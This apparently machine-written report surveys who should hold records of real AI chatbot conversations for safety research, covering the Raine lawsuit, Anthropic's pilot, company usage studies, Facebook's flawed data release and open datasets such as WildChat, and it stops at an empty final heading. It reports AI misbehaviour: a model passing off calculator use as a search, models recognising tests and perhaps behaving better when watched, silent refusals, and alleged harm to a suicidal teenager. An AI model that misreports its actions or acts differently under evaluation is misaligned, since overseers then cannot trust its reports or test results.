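# Independent repositories of real AI conversations: governance, privacy safeguards and who should hold them

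## What conversation records are, who holds them and why researchers want them

A conversation record is the stored copy of an exchange between a person and an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, together with the technical details the system logs with it. The companies that run these systems hold almost all of these records. Researchers outside the companies want them for safety work. They want to learn how often AI systems harm the people who use them and how the harm happens, and to check what the companies report. But the records also contain some of the most private things people write down. A repository is a lasting, documented store of records, with rules on who may use them and for what. Its holder is the organisation with legal and technical control over it. It is an open question whether anyone can build a repository that serves this research without exposing the people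 in the records, and who should hold it.

This report concerns *user-native interaction data*, meaning records of conversations that people had for their own purposes in the AI product they ordinarily use. This excludes conversations that volunteers or paid participants have with a chatbot for a study. For example, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people on Prolific, a crowd-work site, to play customers, such as a traveller booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Real people typed the messages, but they were pursuing goals the study had assigned. In many other tests, a second AI model plays the user.

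### What a record contains and who has one

The core of a record is the text, and any images or files, that the user and the AI sent each other. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, lists other data a record can include: timestamps, session identifiers, the version of the AI system, error logs, refusals, breaches of the usage rules, and whether the user asked for a second answer. It also lists account details that show who the user is, what device they are using and where they are. Nicholas left account details out of his proposals because they make re-identification (working out who a supposedly anonymous record is about) too easy.

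Two further items, the product's memory of the user and the details of an AI agent's tool use, matter more now than they did in 2024. Many products keep a memory of the user between sessions, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers for reasons that neither transcript shows. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks through tools such as web search or a code editor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that one agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls and on the state of the files at that moment. Even a complete record may not show why the user made a request. Nicholas gives the example of a user who wants an email requesting an outstanding payment, who may be running a scam or may just be embarrassed about asking an acquaintance for money.

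ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead cited by the research firm Sacra. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, describes the data as concentrated in a handful of labs. Contractors also see some of the chats, because some companies pay them to read and grade samples. Users can download their own histories from the large chatbots as an export file and give that file to researchers, which is called data donation.

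Academic collections are tiny by comparison. The best known, WildChat, has about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The AI Observatory pools 24,521 conversations from seven older datasets. The problem with relying on the companies' usage reports, the Observatory's co-lead Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, is that "there is no independent source to corroborate it."

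### Four questions and the data they need

Safety researchers do not all need the same thing. Four common questions differ a good deal in the least data that could answer them.

| Question | Least data needed | What that data gives away |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a harm occur? | A random sample of transcripts | Single conversations by strangers |
| How does a harm develop over months? | Linked histories: all of one person's conversations, tied together under a code | Enough of a life for a friend to recognise the writer |
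| Did a new model version change behaviour? | Transcripts with system version and date | When a person wrote, which others can match to dated events |
| Does a misuse detector work on real traffic? | Harmful text in its original wording, both flagged and unflagged | Confessions, threats, and ways around the safeguards |

How well researchers can measure a fault's frequency depends mostly on sample size. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* contains at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that with 100,000 conversations, a fault has to occur about three times per 100,000 for that probability to reach 95%. For a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing a case. A harm that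 reached one ChatGPT user in a million each week would still reach 1,200 people. Policy decisions depend on such numbers. When Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions in 2024, Nicholas observes, nobody without usage data could judge whether the misinformation the block prevented outweighed the useful answers it withheld.

Comparing model versions is hard because users change along with the models. OpenAI gets round this by replaying past conversations with newer models. Its researchers took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. They cut the old model's last reply from each and had a newer model write a replacement. Everything before the reply is the same, so a difference in behaviour comes from the new model or from a flaw in the replay. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*,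 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that replay underestimated "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. In this fault, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to imperfect reproduction of the live environment, including its tools, which is a practical reason to keep tool details in conversation records.

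Detectors of harmful messages need to be tested on real traffic because such messages are a small minority in it. Suppose that 100 messages in a million are harmful, and that a detector catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,100 messages, of which only 99 are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 99% of the messages it flagged would be harmful. To count the harmful messages it misses, someone also has to examine unflagged messages with the offending words still in them. Companies have the most reason to withhold this material. When Anthropic let three outside research groups study summaries of Claude conversations in 2026, it altered or removed the categories that described how users got past its safeguards. These were under 5% of the total in each study, but a researcher testing safeguards would have wanted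 them.

Most of the details that make a record useful also make it revealing. Researchers need linked sessions to see a person getting worse, dates to spot a change of version, and threats left in the text to test whether a detector finds them. The exceptions are names, email addresses and phone numbers, which expose people and which hardly any of this research needs.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) presents only their side, but it is the most detailed public account of what months of linked conversations can show.

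The boy started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for homework on geometry, chemical formulas and Spanish verbs. By late autumn he was telling it about loneliness and feeling nothing. His parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged two or three of the messages a week for self-harm in December and more than twenty a week by April, and that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on the product. A researcher who drew one session at random would have seen chemistry homework in October, and might have seen a worrying remark and a sympathetic reply in December. The researcher could have seen the increase in flagged messages only if the boy's conversations were linked over time.

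According to the parents' filings, the software flagged 377 messages but gave the last photograph their son sent, hours before his death, a self-harm risk of 0%. Anyone who held only the flagged items would not have found that miss. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, they also allege that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content on 12 February 2025, and that their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing suggests a link, but a teenager whose condition was worsening might have written more under any rules. Separating the two explanations would require dated records from many users before and after 12 February, which only OpenAI has.

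The parents learned of the conversations by searching his devices after he died. Their lawyers write that OpenAI's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted the conversations selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In its court filing, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a full reading shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Both sides rely on conversations that the public had at first seen only in extracts. By December 2025 the family wanted only part of the transcripts to stay sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the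 court's decision.

Getting even one person's records through a lawsuit is slow. A San Francisco judge grouped the case with a dozen others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and the court was still appointing lead counsel in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawsuits also tend to follow disasters, so they don't show how many teenagers went through a similar escalation and came out safely. Without that number, researchers can't estimate the risk. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, cites the case to argue that researchers need transcripts linked across sessions, with details of memory and tools. Its reading of the chats should be treated with some care because it advised one side,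 but its argument for linked sessions holds whichever side is right about the cause of death.

### Why simulated users are not enough

Having an AI model play the user costs little and exposes nobody's private conversations. It also lets testers stage dangerous situations that a random sample of real chats would almost never contain. But testers need real conversations to check whether the model imitates users well.

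Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 user simulators with real users in WildChat. They extracted the user's goal from each real conversation and had the simulator pursue the same goal with an AI assistant. A model then described how each user, real or simulated, made requests, what background they gave and how they reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how differently real and simulated users were distributed across them, on a scale where zero means no difference. For coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.246. For writing tasks, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411. The simulator that scored 0.411 had trained on WildChat, so that figure may understate how much it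 differs from real users.

The gap has a direction. Zhou and colleagues found their 31 simulators too cooperative: they supplied all their information up front and seldom pushed back when the AI agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. On a likeness scale from 0 to 100 the best simulator reached 76.0, against 92.7 when the researchers compared people with other people. (Those people were the paid role-players, and customers who really had a flight to catch might be further off still.)

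A model may also detect that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models ranked them correctly between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The study doesn't show whether models look for signs of a test unprompted and behave better when they find them, but a tester cannot assume that they don't. OpenAI's replay study suggests that using real conversations as tests would partly solve the problem. GPT-5.2 classed traditional test sets as tests almost 100% of the time, but did so for only 5.1% of replayed real conversations, close to its rate of 5.4% for real traffic. Those who hold real records can therefore also use them to build tests that models are less likely to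 recognise.

### Where a repository can protect people or fail them

A repository can protect privacy first by limiting what it collects, since it cannot leak data it never held. For the replay study, Williams and colleagues used only chats from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and left out temporary chats and business accounts, so their figures describe only part of ChatGPT use. The holder then removes identifying details from the chats it collects. Direct identifiers, such as a name or an email address, point to a person by themselves, while indirect identifiers, such as a town, a job and an illness, do so only in combination. The holder has to remove enough to keep people from being identified without losing the details researchers need. Whether the cleaned text is legally anonymous is also disputed.

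Storing conversations together makes theft easier, because a thief can get ten thousand people's records by breaking into one system instead of ten thousand accounts. Keeping the code that links histories to people on a separate machine limits the damage. Researchers may be allowed to download the records, but the holder cannot take back a downloaded copy. They may instead work in a secure research environment, a controlled system in which approved researchers can analyse records but not remove them. Researchers can also send in queries without seeing the records at all. In the US drug regulator's Sentinel System, which the Center for Humane Technology holds up as a model, hospitals and insurers keep the health data and researchers receive only the answers to their queries.

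Release covers everything the holder shares outside its organization. This is usually aggregate output, such as counts, percentages or descriptions of groups of conversations. Aggregates can still expose someone, because a category with one person in it describes that person. Finally, deletion tests whether the holder can keep the promises it made at collection. A holder can erase a donor's history from its own servers, but not from the laptop of someone who has already downloaded a copy.

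Views on who should hold conversation records fall into five groups. Supporters of company custody would leave the records with the companies and have them answer outside questions, so that no second copy exists. Supporters of open publication would let anyone read the conversations of people who consent, so that no gatekeeper chooses the questions. A third group would have people donate their own histories to an independent body that could choose its questions, examine the data and publish without the consent of the company it studies. A fourth wants the law to compel access, or a public body to run the store, because they think volunteers and corporate goodwill will miss the most important cases. The fifth would build no store at all, because they expect a large collection of intimate conversations to eventually attract people who want it for something other than research.

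## The case for companies keeping the records and answering questions about them

The companies' records are newer, larger and more representative than any that outside researchers have gathered. WildChat's million conversations are more than two years old, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate the dataset compared with a random sample of Microsoft's Copilot chats. A company can draw a random sample of last month's conversations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relied on one month of transcripts from seven of its own technical staff for *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A few months later, it could study about 250,000 coding conversations through Anthropic.

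Supporters of company custody add that transcripts don't have to leave the company, because researchers receive only counts and short descriptions. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in the paper that introduced Clio, Anthropic's tool for this work, point out that companies also hesitate to release usage data because competitors could learn about their customers from it. A company that refuses to share transcripts may still agree to publish percentages.

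The company can also act on what it finds. Anthropic's analysts used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam. The pattern was visible only when looking across accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts, whereas an outside body with the same data could only have reported them.

In 2024 Nicholas recommended that AI companies pilot larger data-sharing programmes with researchers. Anthropic ran such a pilot in 2026, and it is the best evidence so far on how well companies can serve outsiders while keeping the records themselves.

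### How Anthropic's tool works

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, and a model answers each of them for every conversation in a random sample. For an open question, such as what task the user is working on, the process has five steps:

1. Claude reads the conversation and writes a short answer, under instructions to leave out private details.
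2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups, or clusters, placing each answer in the cluster whose average is nearest.
3. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude looks at samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
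5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

If the researcher supplies fixed options, such as yes and no, the software skips the grouping and counts the answers. Either way, the researcher sees how many conversations fall under each heading and how the answers to different questions overlap.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. It identified the right category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. The researchers found no private information in the final clusters from 5,000 real conversations. However, they concede that free-text descriptions are hard to combine with a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of a published result.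 Privacy specialists at Imperial College London failed to re-identify anyone from the pilot's outputs, although *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on tools of this kind.

### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic started working with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each group chose its own research questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them in a form the tool could run. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the contracts let the company review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy, and the groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

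The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations behind the answers. They could then revise the questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic ran these on about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from ordinary Claude.ai chats, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR's sample included only people who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and it spanned a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after. All three samples left out business customers and developers who use Claude through its API.

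Anthropic's staff read every cluster before passing it on. They redacted or removed 1.9% of the open-ended clusters for Stanford, covering 4.28% of conversations. The figures were 3.33% and 3.85% for Oxford, and 1.8% and 2.96% for METR. The Oxford figures exclude one question that Anthropic dropped because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and share first write-ups. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the write-ups described its method. It also published the outputs each group had received.

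Only Stanford's study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), had appeared in full by early December 2026. It covers 249,834 conversations. In 72% of them, the person led and Claude assisted. Users ran into a problem in 49.7%, most often because the model misread a vague request, and in most of those conversations they actively tried to fix the problem. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones.

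In announcing the study's most prominent result, Anthropic said that over half of Claude conversations involved "consequential" work, which means roughly work that affects outsiders, is hard to undo or could do serious damage inside an organisation. Shao and colleagues' figure is 56% of the conversations that had a task they could rate. Since 34% of conversations had no such task, the share of all conversations is about 37%. They also found that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations, but that counts only the 175,000 in which the user was trying to learn something. The share of the whole sample is 47%. Outsiders can make these corrections because the researchers published the counts.

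The other two groups have released only early results. Oxford found that Claude's warmth correlated with users being more positive, and its refusals with users pushing back, but these correlations don't show which came first. METR found signs that newer models save people more time. It asked Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and checked this method against actual completion times from an earlier study of developers. The estimates correlated with the actual times, but they could still all be too high.

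Anthropic had been working on a similar question in an in-house study of Claude Code, which covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. When METR finishes, readers will be able to compare what two teams with different employers concluded from similar data, which they can rarely do with a company's usage figures.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google have published usage studies of a similar size or larger, but they chose the questions themselves. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, from September 2025, used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, without researchers reading the messages. In February, OpenAI (2026) turned that work into a regular series called OpenAI Signals. It gives shares of messages by age group, country and topic, and by whether the user wants information, wants a task done or is just expressing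 something. OpenAI adds carefully measured noise to the figures under differential privacy, a protection that Anthropic's tool lacks. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the data for download under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) classified 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Their software dropped any cluster with fewer than ten users and matched the rest to official lists of occupations and household activities. Google restricts the final dataset to a small internal team. Two outside economists, Diane Coyle and David Autor, are listed in the report's acknowledgements for guidance and review.

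| Programme | Who chose the questions | What outsiders receive | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Three outside groups | The outputs each group received | Wording of Stanford's questions, arithmetic, conclusions |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | OpenAI's research team | A research paper | The described method |
| OpenAI Signals | OpenAI | Downloadable statistics and definitions | Trends and arithmetic |
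| Google ATLAS | Google | A research report | The described method |

In none of the four can an outsider compare a label with the Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini conversation behind it.

The company programmes also have gaps that matter for safety. Signals leaves out people who opted out of training on their data and anyone who gives an age under 18, so it has nothing on teenagers who are honest about their age. ATLAS leaves out Google Workspace and the content of paid API requests. Strand said that using data from the business products was not even an option, and InternetUA's *Дослідження Google* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Axios, says this is because Google keeps no logs for them. If so, no outside holder could get those records either.

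Signals and ATLAS mostly describe adoption and work, and neither reports how often the product harms someone. But companies do sometimes ask harder questions about themselves. The newsletter theslowai describes an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, that searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the AI was taking over people's decisions. The risk was roughly eight times as high in personal matters, such as relationships and health, as in technical tasks. Publishing that result suggests Anthropic wanted more than flattering numbers. However, Anthropic chose the question, and an outsider with a different concern would have had to persuade the company to study it.

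### Objections and replies

Anthropic chose its partners partly because it already knew them. It says it wanted groups that had expertise it lacked and that it trusted to work through the problems of a trial. METR discloses earlier partnerships with Anthropic and several of its competitors, and says these companies have given it model access and usage credits. Choosing familiar partners is reasonable for a first trial. Anthropic has since put up a form for other interested researchers, and people it would never have picked can rework the published outputs. However, a group that hopes for a second study has a reason not to annoy the company, whatever its contract says about inconvenient findings. Letting an outside panel pick from the applicants would remove much of that pressure while adding little risk to privacy.

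More seriously, the researchers can't read the conversations, so they can't see when a question isn't working. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over weeks. In one in-house study, they also compared Claude's answers with human ratings of conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by sending feedback. The pilot groups could do neither with Claude data, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to practise on WildChat, which leans towards casual and creative use. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

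Stanford's practice round was also small. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until they matched 100% of the time. They scored the new wording on the same conversations they had fitted it to, which makes the 100% weaker evidence. Even on ten fresh conversations, a question that produced wrong labels in one case in five would score 100% about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Shao and colleagues then ran a trial on 10,000 WildChat conversations, but it tested only whether the answers were varied, not whether they were right.

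Anthropic describes several sources of error in its guidance to partners. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when there is no evidence for it. In Anthropic's invented example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and concludes that someone who wants book recommendations must dislike it. If the question is what went wrong, Claude will report a fault even in conversations where nothing did. The instructions for writing descriptions also slightly favour naming harms, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters.

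For these reasons Anthropic advises against using open-ended clusters to say how common a harm is. It recommends fixed options instead, with a "nothing notable" choice where one is needed. But Tamkin and colleagues measured accuracy only for the topic of a conversation, and Anthropic warns against citing their figures to support labels for how Claude behaved or how the user felt. Oxford's study depends on labels of that kind, so the 94% figure doesn't support its results, though they may well be right.

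Supporters can reply that a company could fix this without releasing anything. A vetted outsider could read a few hundred conversations at Anthropic, with the users' consent, and compare them with the labels. Anthropic's staff also caught the misworded Oxford question. But the researchers then lost the whole question because of the company's judgement, and they could not read the conversations to check it.

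Rare harms are also hard to detect, because the software drops small clusters. If the minimum is 50 conversations, a harm would have to appear in at least one in 5,000 conversations to form its own cluster in a sample of 250,000. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect privacy, which would hide more of these harms. A good solution is for the company to use a bigger sample. With ten million conversations and the same minimum, a harm that occurs once in 200,000 could show up.

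The pilot studies could not trace harms that build up slowly, because each drew single conversations at random. A bigger sample drawn the same way would not show one person's decline over months, which the Raine family's lawyers followed. Anthropic holds the histories that link a user's conversations, and says it would revisit its privacy analysis if it supported research that follows users over time.

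The company also pays, reviews and decides whether to continue. Anthropic funded every run of the tool in the pilot, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share. Stanford had a separate grant from the university's AI institute, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic suppressed a finding. But the groups had no right to another round. Anthropic says the pilot was slow and took a lot of resources, and that it still has to work out whether it can expand the programme. Computing is unlikely to be the main cost if a run is still nearly as cheap as in 2024. Most of the burden is probably staff time, since people had to review each design and read every cluster. Thirty groups would need many more reviewers or lighter checks, and a company under financial pressure could stop the programme.

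### Social Science One

Facebook tried a similar arrangement earlier. In 2018 it promised to give academics data on how people used links and posts, for research on misinformation. Social Science One, a group led by academics, gave approved researchers access. The data covered web addresses that people had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017. For each address, researchers could see the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by age, gender, country and political leaning. As in Anthropic's pilot, they worked with totals that the company had calculated.

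In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data it had given researchers was incomplete. The data left out everyone whose political leaning Facebook could not detect, about half of its American users. By then, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), researchers had used the data for two years. Elon University reported that Megan Squire, a computer scientist on the call in which Facebook apologised, said that 47 people were on it and that all their projects were at risk.

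Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had found the error. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021), he noticed that the researchers' data did not match a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published in August. He could see the problem because Facebook had published this second set of figures. The dataset contained some 42 trillion numbers, but its size did not make up for the missing users. If half the users are missing, more data on the other half gives a more precise answer about that half, not about all users.

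Facebook blamed a technical error, and the evidence fits that. In an addendum to an earlier research note, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) checked how the error had affected their work. It had made Facebook look worse by overstating the share of clicks that went to fake news, but correcting it hardly changed their main results. The error may have affected other studies more, particularly any that compared political groups with the general public. Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor who had co-chaired Social Science One, called the episode "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community", as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. He wanted regulation to force companies to share data securely. Cody Buntain, another researcher, told the Times that researchers should have demanded more proof that the data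 were valid, according to Business Insider.

### What an audit of completeness would check

An AI company could make Facebook's mistake in good faith, and researchers who see only clusters would be unlikely to notice. Anthropic brought in outsiders to test the pilot's privacy, but it describes no outside test of whether the samples were complete. Outsiders would need access to internal records to run such a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists system logs, approval emails and decision logs among the materials that auditors of AI companies may need.

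The auditor would start with the system logs, which should show how many conversations the company's servers handled each day, by product, country and type of account. The auditor would compare those totals with the pool from which the company drew its sample and ask the company to explain every difference. Deleted chats, business accounts and people who opted out would explain some of the gap. If half the users were missing from the pool, the auditor would notice at once.

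The next job is to check the filters, including any applied after the sample was drawn. Accounts of the pilot's filtering conflict. Shao and colleagues write that, before sharing the data, Anthropic removed the fewer than 5% of conversations that broke its usage policies. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters about misuse and redacted only those that described ways around its safeguards. If Shao and colleagues are right, most rule-breaking would be missing from the results, whereas Anthropic's account implies that most of it is still there. Stanford's total of 249,834 is close to the planned 250,000, which fits Anthropic's account better, but only someone with the company's processing records could settle the question.

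Auditors could also plant test conversations. They would open different kinds of accounts, hold conversations in several languages and on several topics, and later check whether each conversation had reached the pool. In Facebook's case, test accounts that had never interacted with a political page would all have been missing from the data. The auditors would have to keep the accounts secret from the staff who prepare the data, and remove the planted conversations before anyone counted the results. They should also choose the random numbers used to select the sample, so the company can't draw several samples and keep the one it likes best.

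Finally, the auditor would have to read a random sample of conversations for each important label, including some that the model had marked as free of the problem, and count both the false alarms and the missed cases. If a model marks 1% of conversations as harmful and misses harm in another 1%, the true rate is up to twice the published one. The auditor could do this on the company's premises and take away only the error rates.

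## The case for publishing conversations openly

When an auditor reads conversations inside a company, everyone else has to trust the result. If the conversations are public, anyone can repeat the analysis or ask a question that no gatekeeper would have approved.

For *AI Fiction in the Wild*, researchers in literature and computing examined more than 500,000 English conversations in WildChat and found that over a third involved fiction, including fan fiction and erotica. In more than 30 conversations, one user rewrote the same story about a time-travelling news editor called Meredith Lexington. A company programme with room for three studies would probably not have chosen this study.

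People can search published conversations without knowing how to program. *WildVis* (2024) describes a free search tool for WildChat and another large dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Visitors from 962 internet addresses used an early version more than 18,000 times in two months. Researchers can also use old conversations to study new questions. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) is a study of people's hostility towards chatbots, based on conversations that other researchers had published three years earlier.

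### How the main datasets were made

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to two chatbots in exchange for users' conversations. The chatbots went online in April 2023, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a page explaining that the researchers would collect their messages and might publish them, and then click through a second box that asked only about publication.

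By May 2024 the researchers had 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses to release. Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links in ten languages. The researchers replaced each internet address with a hash, a code that is always the same for a given address but doesn't reveal it, and added the user's country and state. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) relies on these codes to study how users change over time. The codes also let a stranger link one person's conversations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this but write that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual. That depends on the text containing nothing that identifies the user, and redaction software misses some identifying details.

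A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to July 2025, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026). The public file has fewer than the 4.8 million conversations its name suggests, and Hicke and Tomlinson started from about 3.2 million in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026).

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations with 25 models. It came from a website where people compared chatbots, often by putting the same question to two anonymous models side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. The researchers tried to remove conversations with identifying details but deliberately kept unsafe ones. Nearly half the conversations are with one model, Vicuna-13B, and fewer than 1% are with GPT-4.

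Neither dataset is strictly user-native, because people were using a research website instead of their ordinary AI product, which can affect the answers. Ai2, the institute that hosts WildChat, notes that GPT-4's answers on WildChat's site sometimes identified the model as GPT-3, while those on ChatGPT's own site gave the correct version, perhaps because of hidden instructions from OpenAI.

Most large chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for these links and used an automated browser to copy each page, including cited sources and any visible reasoning by the model. They collected 142,808 conversations, of which 102,740 were from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. They argue that anyone who creates a link intends the conversation to be public, though some people did not realise that strangers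 could find theirs. These users were not writing for researchers, which is an advantage over WildChat, whose users knew from the start that someone might publish their words.

*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat every week. By 9 September 2026 it had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, with links from web archives, code repositories and social media. Its maintainers approve each applicant by hand. A row can include the public post where the link appeared. This helps researchers check where a conversation came from, but may also lead them to the poster's account.

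| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat | *sharetrawl* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Free chatbots run by researchers | Chatbot comparison site | Share links, five platforms | Share links, nine platforms |
| Conversations | 1,039,785, then about 3.2 million in the later public file | 1 million | 142,808 | 244,484 |
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024, later extended to July 2025 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to October 2025 | 2022 to September 2026, with weekly updates |
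| Consent | Two screens, the second only about publication | Terms of use | Inferred from the share link | Inferred from the share link |
| Redaction | Software removes names, contact details, card numbers and links | Best-effort removal of conversations with identifying details | Same software as WildChat | Keeps personal information people shared; screens out child-abuse material |
| Terms of access | Open licence that requires attribution | Published on Hugging Face | Non-commercial licence; no attempts to identify people | Approval by hand, for research; no redistribution |
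| Links between one person's conversations | Often possible through hashed addresses | No user code | Perhaps on Perplexity, the only platform with a user count | No user code, but some rows lead to the original post |

### A study anyone can repeat

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines how often a chatbot fails without the user showing any sign of it. For example, a user may believe a wrong answer because it sounds confident. A company that looks only for complaints would miss these failures.

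The researchers started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat's first full release. They removed immediate refusals and anything tagged adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 at random from the rest. After reading transcripts themselves, they defined eight types of invisible failure. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then labelled 1,000 conversations for practice, compared their labels and refined the guidelines under the researchers' supervision.

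When the models judged transcripts directly, they agreed 86% of the time on whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. Potts and Sudhof then had models mark each turn for 63 possible signals, such as a user expressing frustration or an AI refusing without saying so. Agreement rose to 94% when the models judged from a list of the signals marked instead of the transcript.

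Opus 4.6 found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these and a clear sign in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly. In another common type, the AI answers a different question from the one the user meant, and neither points it out.

WildChat's models are old, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of its single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to below 10%, but most remaining failures were still invisible.

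The 79% figure needs some care because in 63% of the sample the user sent only one message, and so never had a chance to complain. In longer conversations the invisible share falls to 50%. A user who leaves abruptly may also have got what they came for. The 94% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it is between two models using the same list of signals, not between models and people. In the test of newer models, Opus 4.6 graded some of its own answers.

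Anyone who doubts Potts and Sudhof's finding can download the WildChat conversations, labels and code, read a few hundred of the conversations that users walked away from, and count how many of those users seem satisfied. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that for the Stanford study of Claude, in which Shao and colleagues found that most users who ran into a problem tried to fix it. This seems to conflict with Potts and Sudhof's finding, but the two studies cover different products and years and define a problem differently, and any of these differences could explain the gap. To find out, someone would need to read conversations from both studies, and only WildChat's are public.

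### The costs of publication

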